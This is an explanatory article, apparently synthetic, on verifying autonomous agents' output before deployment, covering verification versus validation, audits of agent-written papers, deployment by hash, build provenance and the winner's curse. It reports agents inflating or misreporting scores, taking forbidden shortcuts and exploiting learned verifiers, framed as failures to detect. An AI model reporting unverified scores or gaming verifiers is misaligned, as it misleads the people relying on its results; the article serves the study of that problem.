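# Verifying the output of autonomous AI agents before it is deployed

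## What does it mean to verify an agent's output, and who is calling for it?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, with little or no human direction. Most agents today are language models that run in a loop, in which the model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents now deliver software, experiments, research papers and mathematical proofs, often faster than anyone can check them. Verifying an agent's output means deciding, before anyone relies on it, whether to accept it. Verification methods draw on software testing, mathematical logic, laboratory practice and peer review, and much of the work specific to agents dates from 2026.

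### A program that runs three times as fast

Suppose a company tells an agent to speed up a program. The agent rewrites parts of the code, runs the tests, and hours later reports that the program runs three times as fast and passes every test.

The rewritten program is the *artifact*, which is what the agent delivers. "Three times as fast" is the *reported score*, the measure of success that the agent or its test harness gives for the run. The *deployed artifact* is the exact version that goes onto the company's servers for customers to use. It may not be the version that the agent timed, and even if the code is the same, the hardware, settings and inputs may differ. A *verifier* is any procedure, program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. Here it might be a test suite, a second AI model or a colleague who reads the code.

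A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* passes a bad program, as when the new program crashes on empty files but the test suite doesn't include one. A *false rejection* fails a good program, as when a busy machine slows down the timing run and the company throws away a program that really was faster. A stricter standard usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If the company requires a threefold speedup on each of twenty timed runs, few slow programs will pass, but a good one will fail if the machine slows down during any of the runs. For a payroll system, a false acceptance is much worse than a false rejection, while neither matters much for a script that one person runs on Fridays.

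Researchers have run this example as an experiment. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), twelve agents each worked on 32 programs, which makes 384 runs. While working, an agent could inspect the permitted files, build candidate versions and query a public test. Its score came from elsewhere. A separate verifier took the final submission, checked that it was correct, and computed the speedup as *s* = *B*/*T*, the baseline running time divided by the new one. If an agent's submission ran out of memory and crashed, the verifier scored it like any other. The agent's own account of how well it had done played no part. (The published table rests on one run per agent and program, so it cannot show how much a score would move on a second attempt.)

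Sometimes the recorded score also needs checking. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a stage that, after a benchmark has scored an agent, reruns the benchmark's own grader on the saved output and prints any disagreement beside the original score.

### Doing the work right, and getting a result that holds

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and the distinction matters for agents. The research roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as checking whether people or machines built and executed a workflow correctly, and validation as checking whether its result corresponds to physical reality.

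In the fast program example, the company writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the output must do or show. Here, the program must give the same answers as before on specified inputs, in at most half the time. Verification compares the program with that statement. If the program spends most of its day waiting for a database, and the company left the database out of its timing test, the agent can fully meet the specification without customers noticing any difference. Validation then fails even though the verification was sound, because the company specified the wrong thing.

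For software, the company can find this out in an afternoon. In physics, chemistry or biology it may take months, because only measurement can settle whether a result matches the world, and simulation is a poor substitute, as Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out. They think this is also why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation, where a machine can do the checking. Many authors use "verification" loosely for both questions, so it helps to ask which one a given check addresses.

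### Three levels of trust

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) divides verification into mechanical checks, judgment by agents, and judgment by people. The two researchers, at Purdue University, gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope, access to the literature and to computing tools, and a standing instruction to make real, correct, useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more drafts and proofs than the two could read, so the researchers had to ask what could justify trusting any of them.

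Mechanical checks include automated tests, reruns of a computation and proof checkers. The strongest ones check either a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, or a numerical certificate, a file of evidence that a separate program can replay in exact arithmetic. If such a check passes and the proof rests on no unproved assumptions, nobody needs to read the proof to know it is valid. But mechanical checks cannot determine whether the agent proved or computed the right thing, and they cannot repeat a physical experiment.

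A mechanical checker can itself have bugs, as happened in Gusev and Bernal Neira's own runs. Their agents built a system that produces lower bounds for a class of hard optimization problems, together with certificates for those bounds, and first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent then audited the checker and found that it had accepted invalid steps. It had failed to enforce some of the mathematical conditions, and some supposedly exact inferences were off by up to about 2·10⁻¹⁰. After the agents repaired the checker and replayed every record, 188 bounds remained certified, so the first checker had wrongly accepted the certificates for 81. A fresh campaign later certified 203. Nobody has shown any of the 81 bounds to be false, but their justifications were invalid, and a verifier that checks only final answers would have missed that.

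Agents can judge questions that a mechanical check leaves open: whether an argument is coherent, whether a formal statement matches the claim in the paper, whether someone has already published the result, and whether the result matters. In the Purdue runs, every result had to pass at least one review by a new agent with no memory of the work. This kind of review takes few resources and anyone can repeat it, but the reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent that did the work.

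People can make all the same judgments, are more independent of the author than a similar model would be, and have a reputation to lose. But human review is slow, and Gusev and Bernal Neira could not finish theirs.

The three levels catch different things, so human judgment does not always rank highest. For the fast program, a test can show that the old and new versions agree on ten thousand inputs, which no human reader could do. A reviewing agent might spot that the new version has stored the answers to the test questions. Someone at the company has to decide whether a threefold speedup is worth using code that none of its engineers understands. The scheme is based on one team's experience and does not by itself show how often each kind of verifier is wrong.

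### When checking is cheap

The hope is that checking an agent's output takes less work than producing it, and often it does. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a data center months, while multiplying them together takes an instant. The fast program is somewhat similar, since the agent spends hours searching for it and the company spends minutes running tests. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount how about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

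Checking is easy in these cases because the answer includes evidence that a machine can test. Without such evidence, the advantage shrinks or reverses. Even for the Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians were still working through the 166-page report later that month, partly to confirm that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim.

The Purdue corpus shows the reverse case, where checking the output would take longer than producing it. The corpus contained 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programs. At three working days each to check for correctness, novelty and usefulness, the 53 items would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. The agents had needed a few weeks and subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month. Gusev and Bernal Neira call the estimate rough and probably too low, since three days is short for a careful check of a paper-length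 draft. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they acknowledge that this does not establish what fraction of the rest is sound.

Some claims inherently take a lot of work to check. To confirm that a result is new, a reviewer has to search earlier work for the same result. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) describes a related problem in data analysis, where agents can endlessly produce plausible analyses, revise them at will, and keep the ones that look publishable. Rerunning the chosen analysis will reproduce it but won't reveal the analyses that the agent tried and dropped, which a reader would need to know about. On this view, neither a fluent explanation nor one significant result on one dataset counts as verification.

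### The compounds that were not new

One episode did more than any other to draw laboratory scientists' attention to verification. A team reported dozens of newly synthesized compounds from an autonomous laboratory, where robots carry out the syntheses and software interprets the measurements. Later analysis, which Ferreira da Silva and colleagues summarize, found that many were ordered versions of known disordered phases. (Elements occupy separate positions in an ordered crystal but share positions at random in a disordered one.) The software's structural refinement, which fits a model of the crystal to the measured data, was worse than a human expert would accept. One compound had also leaked into the results from the training data. The published correction removed that compound and redefined "novel" for the others to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

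All of these errors could have occurred with the robots working correctly. In the terms above, the leak and the poor refinement are failures of verification, because the team's pipeline did not work properly, while taking a known phase for a new one is a failure of validation. The problem is not limited to one laboratory. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention a similar dispute over a generative model for materials. Critics argued that the highlighted compound had the same structure as a phase known for decades and already present in the model's training distribution.

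The roadmap that draws on this case was published in July 2026 as a technical report of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 28 authors. It updates a 2025 plan for linking autonomous laboratories into a network called AISLE. The earlier plan had five areas of work, called "dimensions", and treated trust as a concern across all of them. The new one makes trust, verification and reproducibility a separate dimension, and safety and governance another. The stated reason is that agents' ability to propose hypotheses and designs has outpaced the means of checking them. The roadmap's scorecard lends this some support. It rates none of the fourteen milestones from 2025 as achieved, six as partly achieved, seven as open and one as reframed, and reports that the areas closest to raw model capability advanced fastest.

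The verification dimension has two new milestones, M15 ("Verification and validation across the lifecycle") and M16 ("Reproducibility and efficiency benchmark"). Both are due in the first year of the two-year plan. The related research priorities are more detailed. They include physical and logical constraints that an agent cannot override, automatic citation checks when a paper is submitted, and measures of how much a workflow's results vary from run to run. Another is *provenance*, the record of the data, code, model versions and steps that produced an output. The plan also calls for a check against measurements the agent does not control before a high-consequence action. It sets no threshold for either milestone, so whether the community has met them in 2027 will be partly a matter of opinion.

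### An agenda without a founding text

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Belinda Mo's position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from accountability. It describes a widening "verification gap" between scientific output and the ability to check it, and cites the growing number of submissions to machine-learning venues as a sign. Science's earlier adaptations, most notably peer review, assumed that others could question contributors and, if necessary, punish them, but this assumption doesn't hold for agents. The paper proposes three criteria for a replacement: workflows that are observable by default, verification that scales, and clear attribution.

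Gusev and Bernal Neira are less concerned about the loss of sanctions. They agree that an agent has no reputation to lose, but argue that anyone can measure its error rate, and they consider a measured record a better basis for trust than a reputation that people seldom check. They still want a person or an institution to be accountable for acting on a review. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because someone has to measure the agent's errors before there is a record to trust.

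NeurIPS's *Who Verifies the Agents?*, a workshop at another large machine-learning conference in 2026, has a somewhat different target. Its organizers also call verification the fundamental bottleneck, but what they want to verify is whether a change to an *agent* is a real improvement, rather than whether one particular output is good. They name three pillars:

- verifiers that resist reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended work;
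- simulation, grounded in the agent's environment, as the ground truth for evaluation;
- signals beyond accuracy, such as delay, cost and calibration (how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate).

The reliance on simulation is in tension with the Oak Ridge roadmap, which warns that only measurement can validate a physical result. Both positions are probably right in their own domains, because a simulated office network can be very close to a real one for a software agent, while a simulated furnace is much further from a real furnace.

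In programming-language research, SIGPLAN's *[PAgE 2026] Call for Papers* (2026) proposes a discipline of "agentic engineering" for specifying, testing, monitoring and repairing agents. Chen, Kong and colleagues have organized a NeurIPS workshop on proofs and code for 13 December (*AI for Verifiable Coding*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

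No single founding text combines these ideas, and the concepts a full account would need are scattered. One is the *mechanical trust contract*, a set of conditions fixed before the work starts that a program can check without relying on the agent's description of its work. In the Oak Ridge roadmap, a scientist writes a similar "durable contract", which includes a version-controlled rubric, to set limits on an automated builder. Another concept is the *downstream reviewer*, a person or AI system that examines an output after the agent has finished and before others rely on it. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* enlists coding agents in this role to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that conference.

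The most public example of the gap between reported and deployed results comes from an open competition, the *Efficient Gemma Challenge* (2026). For six days in June 2026, more than a hundred agents and people tried to make Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, generate text as fast as possible on one graphics processor, and posted their results to a shared leaderboard. The rules forbade degrading the model. The organizers verified official speeds with a *held-out evaluation*, a test on data that the agents could not see or use while working, in this case a private set of prompts.

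After this experience, a participant called chiku-inu decided to build only on results that the independent verifier had rerun. To pass the rerun, a submission had to come within 5% of its public speed and stay under a limit on prediction error. One public score of 509 tokens (word fragments) per second fell to 469 on the private rerun, a drop of 7.9%, and failed. In VIDRAFT's *The Fast Gemma Challenge* (2026), another team reported a verified speed of 510.58 tokens per second and noted that a faster entry, at 535.91, had exceeded the error limit and was never verified.

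Even on this board, most results went unchecked. In a discussion that SeaWolf-AI started on Hugging Face in August, a commenter counted 714 posted results, of which 40 had passed verification, 99 had failed, 574 were still waiting and one had no status. According to chiku-inu, the verifier reran only claims that beat the current record, so part of the backlog was by design. Anyone who built on a result that had not been rerun was relying on the reported score.

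## Why can the deployed artifact fall short of the reported score?

A drop in speed on a rerun, like the one in the Gemma contest, may mean that the first figure was wrong, that the rerun used a different version of the program, or that the program runs more slowly on other prompts. Each cause needs a different fix, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Three gaps that add up

Take an invented example. An agent builds a program that sends customer emails to the right department, and reports that it sorts 90% of a test set correctly. The company reruns the test on the exact version that the agent scored and gets 87%. It runs the test again on the version that is actually on its servers and gets 82%. Then staff check a sample of live emails and find that the program sorted 76% of them correctly. The program does 14 points worse than the agent reported, and the 14 points have three parts:

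| Gap | Calculation | Points | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting gap | 90 − 87 | 3 | The agent copied the wrong number, or had a lucky run |
| Version gap | 87 − 82 | 5 | The agent changed a setting after its last test |
| Setting gap | 82 − 76 | 6 | Live emails include languages that the test set lacks |

In symbols, let *R* be the reported score, *A* the rerun of the version the agent scored, *S* the rerun of the version the company shipped, and *U* the result in use. Then

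*R* − *U* = (*R* − *A*) + (*A* − *S*) + (*S* − *U*).

The equation holds because *A* and *S* cancel, but all four numbers must use the same measure. Speedups are ratios, so their gaps multiply instead: *R*/*U* = (*R*/*A*) × (*A*/*S*) × (*S*/*U*).

A gap can be negative, so if the shipped version is better than the scored one, the improvement can hide a misreport of the same size. Scores also vary a little by chance with every rerun, so a 3-point gap from a single rerun may be noise. The company measured the 5-point difference between the two versions on the test set, and the difference might be larger or smaller on live emails. None of the studies below measures all three gaps on the same artifact, but together they show how each gap arises.

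### Scores that do not match the submitted code

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five autonomous research systems. Each system had written three papers on each of five optimization problems from computing, such as placing AI models on graphics processors (GPUs) or finding cheap routes for data between clouds. A language model extracted the main score from each paper, and the auditors ran the submitted code through the official evaluator five times. They accepted the paper's score if it fell within 1% of the rerun average, or within three standard deviations where the evaluator was noisier than that. People then reviewed every mismatch and confirmed 22 errors:

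| What went wrong | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and the rerun give different values | 13 | The paper reported 12.74, but its code scored 26.24 |
| The score came from a different stage than the submitted code | 4 | The paper reported 25.39, but its code scored 22.79 |
| The paper has no usable main score | 2 | The results section failed to appear in the PDF |
| The paper and the evaluator use different measures | 2 | The paper gave a dollar cost, the evaluator a combined score |
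| The evaluator could not finish running the code | 1 | The program launched a whole set of experiments as soon as it loaded |

Nine of the 13 value mismatches were under 5%, and in all nine the paper reported a better result than the rerun produced. Differences that small could be ordinary variation between runs, but if errors in either direction were equally likely, all nine would favor the paper only about once in 500 cases. The pattern therefore probably has another cause, such as reporting the best of several runs.

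The four scores from the wrong stage all came from Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2. This system searches for a solution in four stages and picks its final code from the first two. But the language model that writes the paper is given summaries of all four, including the *ablations*, which are experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution. In the table's example, the 25.39 came from an ablation. Two of the other papers overstated their results by 56% and 17%, and one understated its result by 4.7%.

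The system did measure the 25.39, but on a different program from the one it submitted, so the discrepancy is a version gap rather than a reporting gap. An auditor who reruns only the submitted code gets a single number for both kinds of gap and has to read the logs to separate them.

What counts as the same version can also be unclear. Another AI Scientist-v2 program tuned its own parameters, but only if a certain environment variable (a setting outside the code) was absent. The official evaluation defined that variable, so the unchanged code skipped the tuning and scored 22.34 instead of 26.26. In a third system, AutoResearchClaw, five of the 15 solutions needed helper files that were missing at the rerun.

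The comparison between systems is weaker evidence than the errors themselves. Meng and colleagues, who work at Google, built one of the five systems, which checks the numbers in a draft against its experiment logs. It was the only one without a confirmed score error. They also had to adapt the other four systems to problems they weren't designed for, and AI Scientist-v2 needed the most rewriting. The counts are slightly inconsistent, since the list of errors includes two failures by DeepScientist on the cloud-routing problem, while the table of pass rates allows for only one. The auditors also didn't estimate how many errors they had missed.

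### Good servers that agents failed to keep

An agent can also find a good version, measure it correctly, and then ship something worse. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers gave each agent a small language model, one H100 GPU and two hours to set up a server that ran the model as fast as possible. Agents could install any software and test their servers with a script. When time ran out, the researchers used unseen requests to score the server that the agent had left running. The score was the speedup over a plain setup in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

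A server also had to pass two gates. The quality gate required at least 95% of the original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. For the integrity gate, another AI agent checked the run for forbidden shortcuts, such as swapping in a smaller model. A run that failed either gate, or left no working server, was scored as 1×, meaning no speedup.

Fifteen agents each tried four scenarios three times, for a total of 180 runs. Of these, 117 (65.0%) passed both gates, 34 (18.9%) failed the quality gate or never completed it, 18 (10.0%) left a server that the evaluator could not reach or run, and 11 (6.1%) failed the integrity gate.

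The researchers then rescored the runs by the best valid server the agent had measured at any point. The table compares the best agent in each scenario with the best result from simple search programs that tried out settings for two hours.

| Scenario | Server left running | Best server seen | Simple search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first token | 3.69× | 7.84× | 5.06× |
| Time per later token | 12.03× | 18.07× | 15.23× |
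| Requests per second under load | 33.93× | 37.21× | 89.00× |
| Balance of all three | 3.66× | 4.40× | 6.10× |
| Overall (geometric mean) | 8.62× | 12.34× | 14.30× |

In the first two scenarios, agents found faster servers than the search programs did but didn't keep them. Under heavy load, the agents never found a competitive server. Agents differed greatly in how much speedup they lost by not shipping their best servers. Claude Opus 4.6 would have doubled its overall speedup by shipping them, from 3.89× to 7.77×, and GPT-5.5 would have gone from 4.22× to 6.81×. GLM-5 lost almost nothing (6.20× against 6.36×), which helped it to second place.

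The gap between versions explains only part of these differences. The best of several measurements tends to be high partly by luck, and the size of the loss depends on the rule that a failed server counts as 1×. That rule isn't harsh, though, since a customer would get nothing from a server that doesn't respond.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had a working server and broke it through a series of changes. The agent started with a compressed number format, relaunched the server, and changed how it executed the model. Then, without first taking a full measurement, it removed the compression and changed the format of the stored context at the same time. The last relaunch crashed, and the evaluator got no results. In the 63 failed runs, the researchers saw no clear case of an agent returning to an earlier, simpler configuration after an experiment went wrong. More time did not help Claude Opus 4.5,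 which averaged 3.37× with two hours and 3.24× with eight.

In a follow-up, two agents did better when they were told to measure a baseline first, change one thing per experiment, log every result, and keep the last 15 minutes for validation. The instructions included no hints about which optimizations to use. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 5 passing runs out of 12 to 11, and from 2.25× to 8.61× overall. GPT-5.4 had less to gain, and went from 10 passing runs to 11 and from 5.08× to 5.51×. Twelve runs per condition is a small sample, but the improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 is large.

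### Faster alone, slower in place

Even the right version with a correct score can perform worse than that score suggests once it is part of a larger system. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that optimized one layer of an image-recognition model. The new code was substantially faster than the old when tested alone, but it made the full model slower.

The reason was the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The isolated test gave the layer new random inputs that were not in the cache, so both versions of the code had to fetch them from slower main memory. In the full model, the inputs were still in the cache because the preceding layer had just produced them. The old code no longer had to wait for its data, so the new code's better way of fetching it helped much less.

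Code that is faster in an isolated test can be slower when its data is already in the cache. In a made-up example, the old code spends 10 microseconds fetching data and 10 computing in the isolated test, while the new code spends 4 and 12. The new code is faster, taking 16 microseconds in total compared with 20. If the data is already in the cache and fetching takes 1 microsecond for either version, the new code is slower, taking 13 microseconds compared with 11.

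Zeng and colleagues describe two other ways isolated tests can mislead. Code that reads past the end of its data may pass an isolated test because the neighboring memory happens to be readable, then crash in the full model. Code that helps a language model read a prompt faster, when it processes many tokens at once, may not help it write the answer faster, which it does one token at a time.

Their remedy is to use isolated tests only for screening. Each promising piece of code *c* then goes into the real model *M*, and the system times the real workload *W*. The system accepts *c* only if the model still gives correct results and

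*L*(*M*[*c*], *W*) / *L*(*M*, *W*) ≤ 1 − *δ*,

where *L* is the running time, *M*[*c*] is the model with the new code in it, and *δ* is the smallest improvement worth having. With *δ* = 0.02, for example, the new code must cut the total time by at least 2%.

With this rule, all ten language-model workloads tested became faster on both types of GPU. On the older A100, one run of Qwen3-32B went from 3,032 to 1,387 milliseconds. The geometric mean speedup was 3.91× on the A100 and 6.98× on the H100. The baseline was unoptimized PyTorch, which is easy to beat, and expert-written code remained faster in some settings. The image-recognition case shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

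A component can also run faster once deployed and still barely speed up the whole system. In their survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) cite AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that sped up some of the code for training Gemini models by 23% on average, but total training time fell by only 1%. If code takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *n* times as fast, the saving is *p*(1 − 1/*n*). With *n* = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, *p* is about 5%, so the 23% figure was accurate but applied to only about a twentieth of the training time.

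Shen and colleagues also compared results for software that divides AI workloads among machines. The largest improvements came from simulators and offline tests. On real clusters, most results were between 1.02× and 1.79×, and in production AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's fleet. Shen and colleagues warn against blaming the simulators for this difference. In one study, the simulator came within 3.7% of measurements on the physical cluster. The studies also used different workloads and baselines, so the difference between their averages does not isolate the effect of the test setting. Measuring that effect requires testing the same artifact in both settings.

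### Five steps before deployment

Each gap has a fairly simple countermeasure, and the order matters:

1. Freeze the artifact. The agent stops editing, and the company saves everything that affects the result, which includes the code, model weights, software versions, settings and startup command.
2. Record its cryptographic hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. For a folder, the company can hash each file and then hash the list of hashes.
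3. Rerun the evaluator on the frozen copy in a clean environment. The result replaces the agent's number.
4. Deploy by hash. The deployment system computes the fingerprint of what it is about to install, and refuses anything that doesn't match.
5. Test the artifact in its real setting before relying on it.

In the email example, step 3 would replace the reported 90% with 87%. Step 4 would remove the version gap, since only the version that scored 87% could reach the servers. Neither step would address the difference between test emails and live ones. To check the effect of that difference, the company could let the program sort live emails for a week while staff continue to sort them by hand, and compare the results.

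*FDE-BENCH* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a clean rerun to grade agents that configure applications to start, connect to each other and stay healthy. When an agent submits, the grader collects only the files that the task names in advance, such as configuration files, and shuts down the agent's live system. It then adds those files to an untouched copy of the project, rebuilds and redeploys everything, and runs hidden checks. An agent gets no credit for making its system work by starting a component by hand, because the next person to install the software wouldn't have that component.

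Seven models each tried 136 tasks once, and the best completed 75.0% of them. Of the 313 failed attempts, 52 did not build, 110 built but never became ready for use, 97 ran but behaved incorrectly, and 54 broke another requirement, such as a ban on storing passwords in plain text. Agents are poor judges of when they have finished such work. Shen and colleagues report that the best agent completed 51.0% of the tasks in DeployBench, a similar test, and that more than half of the failures came from agents that stopped before the deployment had succeeded.

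A clean environment can also cause false rejections. In one FDE-BENCH task, the grader built the submitted program and then tried to download it from a registry, a step the instructions hadn't mentioned. The download failed, so the submission failed. The company in the email example would also reject good programs unless it told its agent how the rerun works.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a version of deploying by hash for software that is itself an agent. Just before the agent runs, a monitor compares its model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions with the approved values, and blocks it from starting if anything differs. The simulation leaves out much of what a real deployment would need to check, including the compiled programs and the machine they run on. It also checks only the first agent that handles a request, not the agents that handle it later.

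### What signed build records and proofs of execution establish

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not where they came from. Software companies document this with signed build records. In-toto is a framework for such records, and each in-toto statement contains an artifact's hash and a claim about the artifact. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standardizes what a claim about a build should include, such as who built the artifact, with which instructions and from which components. A customer can check the signature, compare the artifact's hash with the one in the record, and see which source code the record lists.

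Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a valid signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or true. They work for JFrog, whose proposed format would link each code change to the agent sessions behind it, which current records don't do. The paper describes the design but doesn't report it in operation.

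*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains how a record can be false. An attacker who controls the build machine can insert malicious code during compilation, and the record will still point to the clean public source code.

One defense is to build the program again somewhere else and compare hashes. Anyone can do this if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same file. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) summarizes an industry meeting where participants suggested running builds in parallel, because any difference could reveal tampering or a wrong setting. However, many builds are not reproducible. Compilers insert the time of day or folder names, and one component that isn't reproducible changes the hash of the whole program.

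The alternative is a *proof of execution*, evidence that a particular program ran on particular inputs and produced a particular output. Kettle, a tool from Arko and Asad's company Confidential.ai, produces such proofs for builds with the help of special processor hardware:

1. The build runs in a sealed virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the computer.
2. At launch, the processor hashes the software that it loads into this machine.
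3. Kettle writes an SLSA record of the source code, components, tools and output files, and hashes the record.
4. The processor signs a report that contains both hashes, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes, without repeating the build.

The customer no longer has to trust the company that runs the build machine, but does have to trust AMD or Intel, their firmware and the cryptography. Someone with physical access to the processor and specialized equipment could still defeat the protection. In principle, the company in the email example could run its evaluator the same way and prove to a customer that the 87% came from this program and this test set, which would rule out a misreported score.

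None of this shows that the work is good. Arko and Asad acknowledge that their method proves which source code went into a program, but that if the source contains a backdoor, Kettle will build that too. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any such record as automatic proof that software meets its requirements, was approved by someone with the authority to do so, or is safe. *AI Identity* (2026) likewise says that a record of how someone built an agent cannot establish that the agent acts as its user intends. The email program could have a complete set of valid records and still send 24% of live emails to the wrong department.

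## How much of a best score is noise or selection?

A reported score can be too high even if the agent measured it correctly and shipped the version it measured. When an agent tests many versions and reports the best one, the winner is usually a fairly good version that also got lucky on the test. Its score tends to drop on the next test because the luck doesn't carry over. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

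### How luck grows with the number of attempts

Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of the email program from the previous section. Each version sorts 80% of emails correctly, and the agent tests each one on its own random sample of 400 emails. The scores vary around the true 80% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The agent reports the highest of the 20 scores.

Each score equals 80 + 2*z*, where *z* is roughly a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of *n* draws is below *x* only if all *n* draws are, which has probability Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the probability for a single draw. The average of the largest draw, *m*(*n*), follows from that distribution. For 20 draws it is 1.87, so the best version looks, on average, 2 × 1.87 ≈ 3.7 points better than it is. A version the agent picked before testing would not have this bias.

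If the true accuracies instead differ, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance of the scores is 1² + 2² = 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24. The best version then scores on average 2.24 × 1.87 ≈ 4.2 points above the mean. True accuracy accounts for one fifth of the variance, and with normal distributions the same fraction of the winner's lead is real, so the winner is only about 0.8 points better than the average version.

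| Versions tried | *m*(*n*) | Apparent lead if all are equal | Apparent lead if they differ | Real lead if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Trying more versions helps, but the winner's apparent lead grows five times as fast as its real lead. Measuring each version more accurately can be a better use of the same effort. If the agent tests each of its 20 versions 16 times, the noise falls from 2 points to 0.5, the winner's real lead rises to about 1.7, and the exaggeration falls to 0.4. If it instead uses those 320 tests to try 320 versions once each, the real lead is only 1.3.

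Rerunning a test does not always show that luck inflated the score. The email program gives the same answers every time, so a second run on the same 400 emails will reproduce the inflated score exactly. The winner has to be tested on new emails to show that it happened to suit the old ones.

### Selecting with an imperfect verifier

The same arithmetic applies to a verifier that makes systematic mistakes, such as an AI model that grades code by reading it. Let *G* be a candidate's true quality and *P* the verifier's score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that if the agent keeps the candidate with the highest *P* out of *N*, the expected true quality of that candidate is

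*ρ* × *m*(*N*).

To prove this, write *G* = *ρP* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *Z*, where *Z* is the part of quality that the verifier's score doesn't capture. Since the choice depends only on *P*, the winner's *Z* is zero on average, which leaves *ρ* times the largest *P*. In the email example, *ρ* is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and 0.45 × 1.87 gives the same gain of 0.8 points as before, compared with 1.9 for a perfect verifier.

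The result assumes that the candidates are independent and that *G* and *P* are jointly normal. In a simulation with 20,000 trials per setting, the averages stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula. With *ρ* = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the imperfect verifier achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it drew its data from the assumed distribution, so it can't show whether real verifiers behave this way.

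An agent can partly make up for a poor verifier by generating more candidates, but it needs many more. A verifier with *ρ* = 0.5 needs about 31 candidates to match a perfect verifier's choice among 4, and this ratio rises as the number of candidates grows.

### When the agent can exploit the verifier

Under the formula, adding candidates always helps, though slowly. It may not help when the verifier overrates features that some bad candidates have, because a wider search is more likely to find those candidates.

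Reddy M and Karmakar showed this with tiny programs made of four arithmetic steps. An exact verifier ran each program and counted how many of eight input-output pairs it matched. A learned verifier looked only at which steps the program contained. When the exact verifier chose among 2,048 programs, the winner matched 83% of the pairs on average. When the learned verifier chose, the winner's true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 10%, while the score the verifier gave it kept rising.

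In a larger version of the experiment, with about ten billion possible programs, the winner's true score leveled off instead of falling. At 4,096 candidates, the winner chosen by a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 had only 32% of the true score of the exact verifier's winner, less than the formula predicted. With a better verifier, whose correlation was about 0.77, the winner's true score was still rising at that point. The collapse therefore isn't inevitable, and a stronger verifier at least postpones it.

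The candidates in these tests were random, but an agent that sees its scores can do more damage because it can move toward whatever the verifier overrates. In the small experiment, a search that repeatedly made whichever change raised the learned verifier's score got stuck within about 15 steps, with programs that matched 18% of the pairs. The same search reached 87% when guided by the exact verifier. Retraining the learned verifier every 25 steps on programs the search had just visited raised its result from 18% to 30%.

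Real AI judges have the same weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to short Python tasks, and the same model graded them without running them. The solutions it chose reached 84% of the best achievable test score with two candidates per task, and 73% with 32. None of the candidates was written to fool the judge, but the most overrated of the 32 had a grade that was on average 0.53 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers picked out that solution by comparing grades with test results, so the figure shows how large the errors can get, not how often a judge would choose such a solution. Rescaling the judge's grades to make them more accurate on average wouldn't change its choices, since the same candidate would still come first.

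### How much tuning inflates a benchmark score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the winner's curse in prompt tuning, where a program tries many prompts for a model and keeps the one with the best score. Their correction, SIREN, starts once the tuning is over:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a pool of questions that the tuning never used, and split it in half at random.
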